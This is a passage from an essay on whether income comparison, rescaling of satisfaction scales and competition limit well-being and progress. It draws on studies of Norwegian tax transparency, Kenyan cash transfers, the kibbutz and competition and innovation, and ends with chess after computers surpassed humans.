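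Prati and Senik tried to measure the memory error directly. They asked about 1,600 Americans to rate their lives, and two weeks later asked them how they had felt two weeks before. Hardly anyone's standards should change in two weeks, so they attributed the average difference of 0.12 points to memory. They then assumed that the error is no larger after five years. In support, they found that 557 people in Britain were no more biased when recalling their income from two years ago than from one year ago. But people can work out a past income from the job they had then, which they can't do for a past mood, and five years is much longer than two.

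The result depends heavily on that assumption, because the corrections add up. In the version where the scale only shifts, it moves 5.57 points over nine five-year steps, or about 0.62 points a step. If people underrated their past by 0.74 points instead of 0.12, the shift would disappear. Prati and Senik tried errors of up to 0.6 and still found that satisfaction rose, so the result is fairly robust, though not to every plausible error.

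They also report that their corrected measure tracks life events better than ordinary scores do. In a British sample, events such as a promotion or paying off a debt explained 2.8 per cent of the changes in reported satisfaction, and 10 to 11 per cent of the changes in corrected satisfaction. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the corrected change comes from two answers that people give in the same interview, about life now and life a year ago. Someone who has just won a promotion may assume that the year before was worse.

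### Do life events still count for as much?

Harrison looked for rescaling without relying on people's memories. If each point on the scale now represents a larger change in well-being, an event that affects people as much as it used to should change their scores by fewer points. He used about 650,000 observations from a German panel survey between 1991 and 2022, and measured how much people's scores changed after they lost a job, lost a spouse, separated, found a partner or moved in with one. The average effect shrank by about 35 per cent. If these events matter as much to people as they did in the 1990s, German life satisfaction could be up to 50 per cent higher than reported.

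However, losing a job may be less frightening when new ones are easier to find, and separation may carry less stigma than it did. Harrison allowed for age and for how common each event was, but he could not measure everything that might have made these events easier to bear. His method also cannot detect a change in how people use the happiness scale if all their ratings shift by the same amount, since losing a job would still lower their rating by as many points as before.

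Other methods have found less rescaling. When researchers test how strictly people rate lives by asking them to rate an imaginary person's, they usually find only a modest amount. Harrison points out that people may read these descriptions differently depending on their own circumstances, and that few long-running surveys include them.

Prati and Senik do not claim to rule out adaptation. They regard a flat line in satisfaction and a doubling of it as extremes that each depend on an implausible assumption, and they think the truth probably lies between them. If even a small part of their correction is right, Americans became more satisfied as the country grew richer. The evidence does not show how much more, but it makes the flat line a poor argument that shared gains are worthless.

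### Satisfied people with very little money

If growth in national income has raised satisfaction less than its supporters hoped, perhaps people never needed much money. *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes* (Galbraith, Barrington-Leigh and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 2,966 people at 19 sites on five continents. The participants were Indigenous people and members of other rural communities who live mainly by farming, fishing, herding or foraging. Only 64 per cent of households received any cash during the study period, and at most sites the estimated income was below $1,000 a year per person.

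Their average life satisfaction was 6.8 out of 10. Four sites averaged more than 8, about as high as the richest countries, and the lowest averaged 5.1. By contrast, in the Gallup World Poll, the largest international survey of this kind, no country with less than $4,500 per person scored above 5.5, and only countries with more than $40,000 scored above 7.

Part of this difference comes from the wording. Gallup uses the ladder, which may make people think of money, whereas Galbraith and colleagues asked how satisfied people were with their lives. In recent surveys of the same countries, people's answers to the satisfaction question were about one point higher, and the difference tends to be larger in poor countries. Subtracting one point from the villagers' average leaves 5.8, which is still higher than the average in any of Gallup's poorest countries.

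Other small societies have reported lower life satisfaction. *Happy just because*, a study of three Indigenous societies, found it only slightly above neutral. Galbraith and colleagues also conducted their interviews as part of a project on local knowledge of climate change, so they did not choose their sites to represent all small-scale societies. Their study shows that some communities can be highly satisfied with very little money, but it does not show that poor communities usually are.

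Comparison may partly explain these scores. If everyone in a village is about equally poor, nobody has a rich neighbour to envy. Cantril suggested something similar in the 1960s about the Maasai of East Africa, who he thought might be contented only until outsiders brought them new aspirations. The villagers may also have things that are good for them in absolute terms, such as close families, trust and time spent in nature.

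Galbraith and colleagues could not separate these explanations. Richer households in their sample were slightly more satisfied, but wealth explained only about 5 per cent of the differences between individuals. Including the village people lived in raised the share explained to 35 per cent, and individual wealth then added nothing significant. So something about the villages mattered much more than differences in wealth within them. The estimated effect of living in a richer village, given a person's own wealth, was too imprecise to show whether it made people more or less satisfied.

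Rescaling makes the comparison with rich countries even harder. A villager who has never seen a city hospital may have a different idea of a perfect life from someone in Copenhagen, so the two may mean different things by an 8. To find out whether other people's income lowers a person's satisfaction, researchers need cases where neighbours' or colleagues' incomes change, or become public, while the person's own income stays the same.

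## Norwegian tax lists and Kenyan cash transfers

Norwegians had long had the right to see one another's tax records, but they had to go to a public office during a few weeks of the year and search a printed list. In the autumn of 2001, newspapers put the records on websites with a search box, so anyone could type in a neighbour's or cousin's name and see what that person had earned. This didn't change anyone's income, but people now knew much more about what others earned.

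If comparison affects happiness, the happiness gap between richer and poorer people should have widened once they could easily see how their incomes compared. Perez-Truglia tested this in *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being* (2020), using surveys of Norwegians from 1985 to 2013, and found that the happiness gap widened by 29 per cent and the life satisfaction gap by 21 per cent.

Suppose richer people had scored one point higher for happiness than poorer people before 2001. Afterwards the gap would have been 1.29 points, and the websites would account for 0.29 of that, or about 22 per cent. Comparison as a whole probably accounts for more, because Norwegians could already guess one another's incomes from their houses and cars. The rest of the gap may also include benefits of money unrelated to rank, such as a warm house.

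Perez-Truglia had to rule out other causes of the widening gap. The gap had been stable from 1985 to 2000, which counts against a slow change in the Norwegian economy. After 2001 it widened mainly among people with good internet access, who could use the websites. He found no similar change in Germany, where internet use was also spreading but tax records stayed private. This makes it less likely that the internet had benefited rich people more for some other reason, such as online shopping.

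The result supports the claim that well-being depends causally on standing, but not the constitutive claim that standing is part of well-being. Putting the records online did not itself change anyone's rank, so it would not have changed any part of well-being that consists of rank. It changed how much people knew about their rank and how others treated them because of it. Perez-Truglia found some evidence that people's beliefs about their own position had shifted, though this probably doesn't explain the whole effect. Some children also reportedly looked up their classmates' parents and bullied the classmates whose parents earned little.

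In 2014 Norway changed the system so that people could find out who had searched for them. Perez-Truglia told the American Economic Association that this might discourage people from snooping on their friends. He argued that governments can disclose incomes in many ways and should look for the least harmful ones. If the damage depends on how easily and secretly people can look up each other's incomes, a society can reduce it without changing anyone's income.

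The Norwegian study cannot show whether the country became less happy on average. The gap could have widened because richer people felt better, poorer people felt worse, or both. Researchers need a comparison group that did not get the information to tell which happened.

### Colleagues' salaries and the choice of reference group

In a study published in 2012, the economists David Card, Alexandre Mas, Enrico Moretti and Emmanuel Saez emailed a random selection of University of California staff about a website where a Californian newspaper had listed the salaries of state employees, including theirs. A few days later, they asked these staff and a comparison group they had not emailed how satisfied they were with their pay and their jobs.

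Employees who earned less than the median for their department and occupation became less satisfied when they heard about the website, and more likely to say they would look for another job. Those who earned more than the median became no more satisfied. An employee's pay rank among colleagues mattered more than the size of the pay gap.

This is worse than zero-sum, because some people lost and nobody gained. But it is better news for a utopia than a zero-sum result, in which people would enjoy being ahead as much as others disliked being behind, and a society could remove the dislike only by removing an equal amount of enjoyment. In California, people seem not to have enjoyed being ahead. But the experiment measured satisfaction with pay and work, not with life as a whole, and only for a short time.

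A Finnish experiment reported in *Which Reference Groups Matter and How?* (Xu, Metsälampi and colleagues, 2026) had a happier result. The researchers invited 20,000 people aged 35 to 45 to an online survey, and about 6,600 took part. They guessed how their disposable income ranked among people of their own age, municipality, education or occupation, and among all Finnish adults. The researchers then told some of them their true rank in one of these groups, and told a control group nothing.

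People who learned they ranked higher than they had guessed became more satisfied with their income and thought it fairer, while those who learned they ranked lower reacted the opposite way. People who had guessed correctly hardly changed their answers, which suggests that the new information caused the changes in the other two groups.

About 90 per cent of participants had underestimated their rank in the country, and 70 per cent their rank in their occupation. Because underestimates were far more common than overestimates, telling everyone their true rank made them more satisfied with their incomes overall. The average rank people believe they hold can rise even though the average true rank is fixed, so a society can make people feel better about their standing without moving anyone up. This works only once, though, because people who already know their rank no longer underestimate it.

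Learning their rank within a narrow reference group, such as people with the same education, strongly affected participants' satisfaction with their income, while learning their national rank had a small effect that could have been due to chance. When Xu and colleagues let other participants choose which rank to see, they most often chose their rank within their occupation and seldom their rank within the country.

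Easterlin argued that growth fails to raise happiness because people compare themselves with a national norm that rises with it. The Finnish result suggests that people compare themselves with those closer to them, such as colleagues. This does not make growth any more effective, since colleagues' pay tends to rise with it too. If so, a few enormous fortunes might trouble people less than an unexplained difference in pay between two people in the same office. A small community of equals also cannot expect to escape comparison, because its members compare themselves with one another.

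Xu and colleagues found that learning one's rank had weaker effects on life satisfaction than on satisfaction with income, and they could not measure the effects on life satisfaction precisely. The Norwegian study, by contrast, found a clear effect on life satisfaction. Each Finn saw a single private number shortly before answering, whereas Norwegians lived for years with websites that showed their incomes to everyone they knew. We would expect this difference in results if part of the harm comes from other people seeing one's income, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to prove it.

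### Two experiments with cash in Kenya

Information about incomes does not change what anyone can buy. In western Kenya, however, the charity GiveDirectly gives poor households large sums of money with no conditions attached, so researchers could study what happens when some people in a village become richer.

Between 2011 and 2013, GiveDirectly chose recipients by lottery within villages, so some poor households got money while equally poor households did not. Johannes Haushofer, James Reisinger and Jeremy Shapiro reported the effect on the neighbours in *Your Gain Is My Pain* (2015). Sally Murray wrote on SciDev.Net that the study covered 60 villages, that transfers averaged $357, and that life satisfaction fell among those who received nothing.

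A later version of the paper used a broader index of psychological well-being, on which the neighbours' loss was about half as large as the recipients' gain. If each transfer lowered two neighbours' well-being by that much, their losses would roughly cancel the recipient's gain.

However, life satisfaction was the only part of the index that fell. A neighbour's windfall may have made people less satisfied with their lives without making their days more stressful or less pleasant. It may also have caused rescaling, if seeing a neighbour's new metal roof raised people's idea of the best possible life.

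The second experiment was much larger. Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022), in *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, studied 653 villages with about 300,000 inhabitants. GiveDirectly, which one of the researchers had co-founded, paid more than 10,500 households about $1,000 each, three quarters of a recipient household's normal annual spending.

This time, every qualifying household in the randomly selected villages got the money. A household qualified if its home had a thatched roof, as about a third did. The researchers also selected two thirds of the villages in some areas and one third in others, which let them measure how far the effects of the money spread.

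Eighteen months after the payments began, households that had received nothing were spending 13 per cent more than they otherwise would have. In money terms, this increase was almost as large as the recipients', though recipients had probably spent more in the first few months.

The money reached other households mainly through local trade. Recipients spent most of it in nearby shops and on local services, and businesses took in far more, even in villages where nobody received a transfer. Average prices rose by only 0.1 per cent. Egger and colleagues suggest this was because many businesses had spare capacity. The average non-farm business had 1.9 customers an hour, and a miller with so few customers can serve more people without a second mill. As business improved, wages rose, and higher wages account for most of the extra income of households that received no transfer.

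These households were neither running down their savings nor borrowing. This is evidence against a gloomier explanation for their extra spending, that they were trying to keep up with neighbours who had new furniture.

Egger and colleagues found that psychological well-being did not fall among people who received nothing. Their average score rose slightly, but the rise could be due to chance. Nesterak summed up the results in *What Happens to People and Businesses When Cash Transfers Scale?* by writing that everyone seemed better off. That fairly describes spending, but the evidence on how people felt is weaker.

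Orkin and Ridley's review, *Psychology and Cash Transfers*, reports an estimate that doubling a household's income through cash raises well-being by 0.2 standard deviations in the first year. If equal percentage increases have equal effects, a 13 per cent rise would raise it by roughly 0.035. The Kenyan estimate for a similar index, of how safe people felt from crime, had a standard error of 0.07, so an effect half that size would be very hard to detect. The larger trial is therefore good evidence against serious harm to neighbours, but a small loss from comparison could have cancelled out a small gain from higher wages.

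### Why the neighbours reacted differently

Local trade is one reason for the different results, but probably not the main one, because most programmes do not seem to make recipients' neighbours richer. *Spillover Effects of Transfer Programs* (Baseler, Gazeaud and Snowberg, 2026) compared experiments in which people received cash or goods, and found a negligible average effect on the spending and assets of those left out. The Kenyan programme may have been an exception because it was so large, at more than 15 per cent of local annual output.

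Baseler and colleagues found that the effect on people left out of a programme depended on how it chose its recipients. People excluded by a lottery within their village had lower psychological well-being in the longer term, especially if they were poor, but there was no such harm to people excluded by an eligibility rule. This matches the two Kenyan studies. It also fits *Cash Transfers and Social Preferences of Children* (Haushofer, Larreboure and colleagues, 2023), which found some evidence of lower well-being among both adults and children in neighbouring households, even though the programme had no lasting economic effects.

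One explanation is that people object to the lottery. A mother whose roof is thatched like her neighbour's sees no reason why the neighbour should get a year's income and she should get nothing. Baseler and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind. On this view she minds being treated unfairly, not having less than someone else, and a utopia could prevent the unfairness by having rules she accepts.

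The other explanation is that a lottery leaves out different people. Under the thatched-roof rule, the households that got nothing in a selected village were mostly better off already, so the money brought their poorer neighbours closer to them without necessarily putting anyone ahead. In a lottery, the people left out fall behind others who had been no better off. A rule that arbitrarily left out some poor households without a draw would help to separate the two explanations, because those households would fall behind in the same way.

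Neighbours could see the new wealth in both programmes, so visibility alone does not determine how people react. People also do not notice every change in inequality. Cerkez and colleagues (2024) studied programmes for poor households in Pakistan in an experiment with 15,000 households, and found that perceptions of inequality shifted less than measured inequality did.

Comparison can affect the recipients as well. In *Does money buy happiness?*, a study of a cash programme in Zambia, recipients' happiness seemed to depend more on how poor they felt compared with other households in their community than on how much they consumed. If so, a programme that paid the whole community might do less for each recipient household's happiness than one that paid only a few. But the programme did not randomise how poor people felt, and someone who is happier for another reason may also feel less poor.

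### When someone else's gain is good news

Seeing others get ahead can also encourage people. The economists Albert Hirschman and Michael Rothschild (1973) illustrated this with a traffic jam in a two-lane tunnel. When the other lane starts to move, drivers in the stationary lane cheer up, because they take it as a sign that their own will move soon. If it doesn't, they become angrier than before.

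This might explain why the harm from village lotteries appears only in the longer term. Households that miss the first round may hope for a second, and become unhappy when it never comes. The experiments did not test this.

Workplaces provide better evidence. Zoë Cullen and Ricardo Perez-Truglia (2022) told employees of a large bank how much other people there earned. Employees worked harder when they discovered that their managers earned more than they had thought, particularly if those managers were only a few promotions above them, but worked less when they discovered the same about their peers. A manager's salary shows what an employee might earn one day, whereas a peer's higher salary suggests that the employer values the peer more. Hours of work do not measure well-being, but the result shows that a pay gap can encourage or discourage people depending on what they infer from it.

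People can sometimes benefit from bad news about their relative income too. Finns who learned that they ranked lower in their occupation than they had thought became less satisfied with their incomes, but they went on to earn more that year, according to official records. Perhaps they asked for a rise or took on more work.

Relationships matter as well as prospects. In Tanzania, Ferrer-i-Carbonell found that when close neighbours consumed more, people with weak ties to their community were less satisfied with their lives, while people with strong ties were more satisfied, possibly because they were pleased for their neighbours. In the United States, Cheung analysed data on more than 1.7 million people in 2,425 counties and found that the income of those around them affected people's well-being more strongly in more unequal counties.

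Both findings are correlations, and other differences between the people or places may explain them. Close neighbours in a Tanzanian village may share food and lend one another money, for example, in which case they benefit from having a richer neighbour. But this is also a reason to doubt that comparison does the same amount of harm everywhere, because people who share their gains have a reason to want their neighbours to do well.

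### Which goods people judge by comparison

All these studies are about money, which may be unusually easy to compare. Sara Solnick and David Hemenway (1998) asked 257 students, teachers and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health about other goods as well. For each good, respondents chose between a world where they had more than other people and one where they had more in absolute terms but less than others.

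For income, Solnick and Hemenway asked respondents to choose between earning $50,000 while others earned $25,000 and earning $100,000 while others earned $200,000. They told respondents that prices were the same in both worlds, so the second income would buy twice as much. About half chose the $50,000.

The half who preferred to earn $50,000 need not have cared mainly about being ahead. Choosing the second world doubles a person's income but moves it from twice the average to half the average. In the relative-income formula from the previous section, that counts as one doubling of absolute income and two halvings of relative income. Someone would therefore choose the first world if they gave relative income just over half the weight they gave absolute income.

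The answers varied a lot between goods. People were most likely to prefer being ahead of others in physical attractiveness or praise from a supervisor, and least likely to prefer it in holidays. Most would rather have four weeks off while others had eight than two weeks off while others had one.

One explanation is that people want some of these goods partly as a way to get other things. Praise from a supervisor may help someone win a promotion, and attractiveness can help in competing for partners, whereas a week by a lake is just as restful if a colleague gets two.

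These were hypothetical choices by people at one elite university, and they show what people think they would prefer rather than how they would feel. Some may not have believed the survey's assumption that prices would stay the same when everyone else earned twice as much as they did. Someone with half the average income might well be outbid for a house near good schools. If respondents were worried about that, they cared about earning less than others because of what they would be unable to buy.

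If the answers are a fair guide, a society that becomes more productive could lose less of the benefit to comparison by taking some of its gains as free time instead of income. People might still compare how they spend that time, and a week by the lake can seem modest next to a colleague's photographs of an expensive resort. But the benefit of resting would not depend on anyone else resting less.

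## The kibbutz and the claim that progress needs rivalry and risk

A society that used its gains to have more free time might make fewer gains later. This worry motivates the argument from stagnation, whose first premise is that progress needs competition and risk.

Kant's *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784) contains one of the strongest versions of the claim that progress needs rivalry. Kant thought that people have an "unsocial sociability": they want company, but each also wants to have their own way and expects the others to resist. This resistance, he argued, overcomes their laziness. Vanity, greed and a desire for power drive them to seek rank among people they can't stand but can't leave. Without these unpleasant traits, Kant wrote, people would live like the shepherds of Arcadia, the countryside of Greek and Roman poetry. They would be contented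 and fond of one another, but their talents would stay hidden.

Kant thought that human reason could develop fully only in the species, over many generations, because one life is too short. He held that nature's purpose is for people to make themselves worthy of well-being, whether or not they get it, and he did not say that rivalry makes them happier. By his account, then, the shepherds may be well off, but they lack developed talents. A perfectionist would consider that a serious loss, but a hedonist might not.

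He wanted rivalry to take place under laws that protect everyone's freedom. He compared citizens to trees in a forest, which grow tall and straight because they compete for air and light, while trees that stand alone grow crooked. The comparison makes rivalry look better than it is, because it leaves out the many saplings that die in the shade of a dense forest. A spreading oak in a field is also healthy, even if its wood is less useful to a carpenter.

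In *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, a translated 1968 lecture, the economist Friedrich Hayek (2002) gave an argument for competition that does not depend on vanity. He saw competition as a way to discover facts that nobody yet knows. It would be absurd to hold a race or a poetry contest if we already knew who would win. In the same way, people learn through a market what others want and who can make it most cheaply, partly because those who guess wrong are disappointed. A weaver whose pay falls learns that others now need her cloth less, even if she weaves as well as ever. Hayek thought prices were more important for guiding people's choice of work than for making them work hard.

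Hayek compared the market to a game of skill and luck whose rules increase the total payout but leave each player's share partly to chance. Some people's incomes have to fall through no fault of their own, in absolute terms as well as relative to other people's. He thought that only a rapidly growing economy might prevent the absolute losses.

He conceded that nobody can measure how well competition uncovers unknown facts, because nobody has a list of those facts. We can only compare societies, and he thought those that used competition had clearly done better historically. *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure* (2013) objects that innovation has unpredictable consequences, so rapid discovery does not prove that the public benefits.

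### Motivation, selection and variety

Kant and Hayek describe different effects of competition. It motivates people to try harder, selects the better option, and produces many different attempts. Each effect is a problem for a utopia only if it depends on the losers living badly.

Motivation depends on the gap between winning and losing, which can exist at any level of income. A contest that pays the winner £50,000 and the loser £10,000 has the same gap in pounds as one that pays £80,000 and £40,000, but the loser of the second can live decently. The two gaps probably feel different, however. If well-being rises with the logarithm of income, the gap in well-being is ln 5 = 1.61 in the first contest and only ln 2 = 0.69 in the second. To match the first, the second would have to pay its winner £200,000. Protecting losers therefore either weakens the financial motive or requires larger prizes.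 But money is not the only motive, since people also work hard out of curiosity or pride and compete in games for fun.

Competition can select among options without selecting among people, so in Trotsky's future an engineer whose canal design loses need not become poor. Markets are harsher because they steer people away from unwanted work by cutting their incomes. Hayek objected to protecting people from any fall in their accustomed standard of living, because that would stop markets from steering them this way. That is different from objecting to a guaranteed minimum standard of living.

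He even proposed his own protection against falling pay. Employers as a whole would guarantee workers' average real income for a year at a time. Each group of workers would get five sixths of its previous pay in regular instalments, and the rest would depend on profits in its firm or industry. Falling pay could still move people out of a declining trade, but it could not fall by more than a sixth in a year. The plan sets no permanent minimum, so a group that never received the profit-based part would be on less than half its original pay after four years ((5/6)⁴ is 0.48). A society could add a minimum and let pay vary above it, which would weaken the incentive to change trades mainly for people whose pay was already close to the minimum.

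Variety requires that people have the freedom and means to try unusual things. Hayek warned that discovery stops when the majority can prevent a few people from experimenting. None of this requires failure to be painful, and a machine can search for discoveries without failure causing it pain. Fear of a painful failure may also lead people to copy something safe.

### A hundred ventures that will probably fail

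Suppose that 100 people each start an independent venture with a 2 per cent chance of success. The chance that all of them fail is 0.98 to the power of 100, or about 13 per cent. So there is about an 87 per cent chance that at least one succeeds, although any given founder will almost certainly fail. On average, two ventures succeed.

This works only if the ventures are different. If all 100 founders bet on the same idea, and it has a 2 per cent chance of being right, they all succeed or fail together, so the chance of any success is only 2 per cent, however many people try.

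Progress in this example needs many failed ventures, but not necessarily ruined lives. Suppose each success is worth £10 million, and supporting a founder for a year after a failure costs £50,000. On average, the successes bring in £20 million and supporting the other 98 founders costs £4.9 million, so a levy of about a quarter of the winners' gains would cover the support. In the 13 per cent of cases where nobody succeeds, the money would have to come from elsewhere, such as a reserve from better years.

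Insurance could also increase the number of attempts. If fear of ruin deterred 70 of the 100 founders, the chance of at least one success would drop from 87 to 45 per cent.

One objection is that insurance weakens effort. Founders who will be fine whatever happens may go home early, or start ventures they know are hopeless. If insurance halved each founder's chance of success to 1 per cent, 100 founders would have only a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one success, and it would take 200 founders to restore that chance to 87 per cent. Whether insurance helps therefore depends on how many more attempts it encourages and how much it lowers each one's chance of success. This is an empirical question, so we need to look at a community that insured its members almost completely.

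### How the kibbutz kept people working

Trotsky expected people to compete passionately with no money at stake, and the Israeli kibbutz comes close to testing this. Settlers founded the first one, Degania, in 1910, and most of the others date from the 1930s and 1940s. Members owned everything in common, ate in a communal dining hall and received equal shares, however much each produced. In *Lessons from the Kibbutz on the Equality-Incentives Trade-Off* (2011), the economist Ran Abramitzky treats equal sharing partly as insurance. In the early days, malaria and other illnesses could keep up to half the workers in bed on a given day, but sick members and their families still got their share.

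Equal sharing lasted in the kibbutzim for most of the twentieth century, even though economists would expect members to shirk, the most able to leave for better pay, and less productive people to want to join. For many years, kibbutz members also had a higher standard of living than the average Israeli.

Kibbutz members' working hours show little sign of shirking. In all four censuses that Abramitzky examined, from 1961 to 1995, working members had longer work weeks than other Jewish Israelis, both urban and rural. But long hours don't show that people worked well. By 2005, many kibbutzim had introduced unequal pay. In a survey that year, members of the more equal kibbutzim generally rated their community's work ethic lower than members of the less equal ones did, even among kibbutzim of similar wealth. The more equal kibbutzim did better on social atmosphere and cultural life.

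Many founders worked hard because they believed in socialism and in settling the country. Kibbutz schools taught children the same values, but each generation was less committed than the one before, partly because its members were born into the kibbutz rather than choosing it.

Kibbutzim also relied on members to watch one another. An orange picker could count the bags a colleague filled, and that colleague was also a neighbour whom everyone saw at dinner and gossiped about. Abramitzky quotes a veteran of Degania who recalled that nobody said a word to a man who shirked, but the atmosphere around him in the dining hall made him leave the next morning.

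Equal pay therefore did not abolish rank. The members with the best reputations for work took turns as secretary, treasurer and farm manager, and the prestige of these posts rewarded their effort. Nozick had expected something like this of a society that equalised wealth. We cannot tell from the posts and the gossip how fiercely members competed for esteem, or how much it bothered those who had little. But the man at Degania lost his home and his community over something that had no effect on his pay. The kibbutz shows that esteem and shame can provide much of the incentive that wages otherwise would, at least in communities that average 440 people, but not that people will work hard when nothing is at stake.

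The kibbutz also limited the talents its members could develop. For many years it did not let them go to college. By the 1970s they could study subjects the kibbutz needed, such as agronomy, but not law, because a qualification that was useful elsewhere would have made it easier to leave. Members still averaged more years of schooling than comparable Israelis, because almost all went to secondary school, but they were somewhat less likely to have a degree. A utopia that wants people to develop their abilities could not keep its members by restricting what they study.

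### Who left, who joined and why pay became unequal

Abramitzky followed 1,577 working-age people who lived in a kibbutz in 1983 and found that 343 of them, about 22 per cent, had left by 1995. Those with more education and skill were more likely to leave. Such people are also more likely to leave other rural areas for cities, but the pattern was stronger in the kibbutzim.

Even so, people were less likely to leave a kibbutz than to leave other rural areas. This may be partly because leaving was expensive, since members had no savings of their own and could not take a share of the communal property with them. *The Limits of Equality* (Abramitzky, 2008) found that a kibbutz's wealth gave members a further reason to stay, and that richer kibbutzim stayed more equal.

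Newcomers tended to be less productive, as economists would expect. People who moved into a kibbutz between 1983 and 1995 had been earning about 20 per cent less than people who did not. The difference would probably have been larger if kibbutzim had accepted everyone. Applicants lived there for a trial period of one or two years before the members voted on them, and from the mid-1980s a central organisation turned away people with especially little education or skill. The Forward's *Why the Idea of an Egalitarian Kibbutz Was Always a Myth* quotes a passage from *The Mystery of the Kibbutz* in which Abramitzky asks whether excluding weak members of society is consistent with equality and mutual aid. This selection limits what we can learn from the kibbutz about a utopia for everyone, which could not turn anyone away.

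Equal sharing came under pressure in the 1980s. Many kibbutzim had borrowed heavily and could not repay their debts after the government raised interest rates to stop inflation. In the 1990s, a high-tech boom raised what skilled members could earn in the cities. From the late 1990s, kibbutzim began to pay members market wages, which required the approval of at least three quarters of the votes. By 2004, only about 15 per cent still had full equal sharing. Kibbutzim in the more socialist of the two main movements were almost 20 percentage points more likely to keep it than those in the other. Debt, outside wages and weakening belief all contributed to the decline of equal sharing, so it cannot be explained only by how hard people work for equal pay.

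Abramitzky, Ben-Porath and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Labor Market Liberalization on Political Behavior*, offer better evidence on that question. They used about 14,600 survey answers from 240 kibbutzim. Because the kibbutzim changed their pay systems in different years, the researchers could compare those that had changed with those that had not. On a scale from 1 to 5, unequal pay raised members' rating of the work ethic in their kibbutz by 0.49 points, from an average of 3.11, and their rating of its economic condition by 0.21 points, from 2.94. Their rating of relations between members did not improve.

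These are opinions, and people who had just voted for a reform had reason to believe it was working. School results are harder to explain in this way. Abramitzky and Victor Lavy found that pupils got higher grades and were less likely to drop out after their kibbutz moved away from equal sharing. The critics of utopia seem to be right that unequal rewards increase effort.

The kibbutzim that introduced unequal pay still taxed members' wages to support the old and those with very low earnings. The reform reduced members' support for overall equality by about 4 per cent and increased their support for helping weak members by about the same amount. Older and less educated people, who were likely to fall behind, came to favour market pay about as much as everyone else did. Abramitzky and colleagues suggest that these members may have lost ground relative to others but not in absolute terms, because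 the kibbutz as a whole was doing better. These members may also have thought that the kibbutz would not survive without the reform, since their children might leave.

Members also thought their kibbutz was only slightly less equal than before, although their pay now differed. Abramitzky and colleagues suggest that people may have been discreet about their salaries and avoided showing off what they bought. If so, the kibbutzim introduced unequal pay without the publicity that did harm in Norway.

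All this evidence is about effort, and we can learn much less from it about how producers discover what is worth making. Kibbutz farms and factories sold their products in a market economy, where competing with other producers helped them find this out. A whole society without rival producers would have to find it out in some other way.

### Does more competition bring more innovation?

Research on firms gets closer to Hayek's question. In *Competition and Innovation*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) studied 311 British firms in 17 industries between 1973 and 1994. They measured innovation by counting patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited more often. They measured competition as 1 minus the industry's average profit margin after the cost of capital. For example, competition is 0.95 if firms keep £5 of every £100 of sales, and 1 if they keep nothing.

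They found that innovation first rises with competition and then falls. Their preferred estimate puts the peak at a profit margin of about 5 per cent, close to the typical level in their data. The same formula implies about 36 per cent fewer patents than at the peak when the margin is 10 per cent and competition is weaker, and about 31 per cent fewer when the margin is 1 per cent and competition is stronger.

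Innovation can affect competition, because a firm with a successful invention may drive its rivals out. To account for this, Aghion and colleagues used changes in competition that came from government policy, such as privatisations, the European single market and action against monopolies, and found that the curve kept its shape.

They explain it by comparing firms that are level with firms that have fallen behind. Suppose that two firms with equally good technology each earn a profit of 10. If one gets ahead, it earns 30 and the other earns nothing. Getting ahead is worth 20 to a firm that is level, and catching up is worth 10 to a firm that is behind. If fiercer competition cuts the profits of level firms from 10 to 2, getting ahead is worth 28 and catching up is worth only 2. Fiercer competition therefore gives level firms more reason to innovate and gives firms that are behind less.

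The overall effect depends on how many industries have evenly matched firms, and competition changes that number. When competition is weak, firms that are behind have good reason to catch up, but evenly matched firms have little reason to pull ahead. Most industries are therefore evenly matched and would innovate more if competition increased. When competition is fierce, one firm soon gets ahead and the other has little reason to catch up, so more competition mostly discourages firms that are behind.

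This supports only part of the argument from stagnation. Firms that face little competition do innovate less, as the argument predicts, but so do firms that are too far behind to catch up. Either too little or too much competition can therefore slow a society's progress.

Later studies have found different patterns. *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation* (Griffith and Van Reenen, 2021) reviews them and lists several that support the curve, with data from countries such as Switzerland, France and the Netherlands. But Hashmi found that innovation fell as competition rose in American data, perhaps because American firms were less evenly matched than British ones. Beneito and colleagues found that innovation rose with competition in Spain. Correa re-examined the 2005 model and found a positive relationship before 1982, when the United States set up a new court for patent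 appeals, and none afterwards.

Griffith and Van Reenen conclude that the curve has held up reasonably well, but the relationship is on average more positive than negative. Griffith co-wrote the 2005 study, so she is not a neutral judge. Evidence from American competition policy is also mixed. Innovation increased substantially after the government broke up the telephone company AT&T, but a study of illegal cartels found more innovation while the cartels were operating than after the authorities suppressed them, possibly because the firms had more money for research.

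In their Spanish study, Beneito and colleagues come closest to saying that progress depends on the fear of ruin, because they suggest that inefficient firms innovate when competition threatens to put them out of business. But a firm can go out of business without ruining the people who work there. Griffith and Van Reenen do not recommend protecting industries that have fallen behind, but they say that governments may need other policies to help workers who lose their jobs. Managers would still have a reason to keep their firm in business even if the worst its staff faced was a few months of looking for other work.

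## Chess, Go and mathematics after machines overtook people

Machines are now the best at chess, the board game Go and much of mathematics, whereas the winners in the earlier cases were people or companies. Talent and training are unlikely to make a human the best again. If living well required being the best, even the human champions in these fields would now be missing out on a good life. If progress required people to outdo one another, mathematics should have slowed down once machines started producing the main results.

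### Chess after Deep Blue

In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Programs kept improving, and one that runs on a phone can now beat any human. Chess still became more popular. Chess.com, the largest chess website, passed 100 million registered members in December 2022, though many of those accounts are inactive, and the pandemic and the television series *The Queen's Gambit* probably explain much of the growth.

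Kasparov went on playing, and was still top of the world rating list when he retired in 2005. Players compete for human titles, and tournaments ban anyone who secretly consults a program. Programs have their own championships, where they play far better than any grandmaster, but far fewer people watch. Spectators at human events often use a program to see who is ahead while cheering for one of the players.

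Under the rank formula from the section on income, a chess player's rank can depend heavily on whether machines count. The best of 1,000 players outranks all the others, so that player's rank is 1. If one unbeatable program joins the group, the rank falls only to 0.999. But if 9,000 copies join instead, each on its own phone, the best human outranks 999 of 9,999 others, and the rank falls to 0.1. If chess players ranked themselves against every phone, nearly all of them would think they were hopeless. Most seem to compare themselves with other people, usually those at their own club or level.

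### Why Lee Sedol retired

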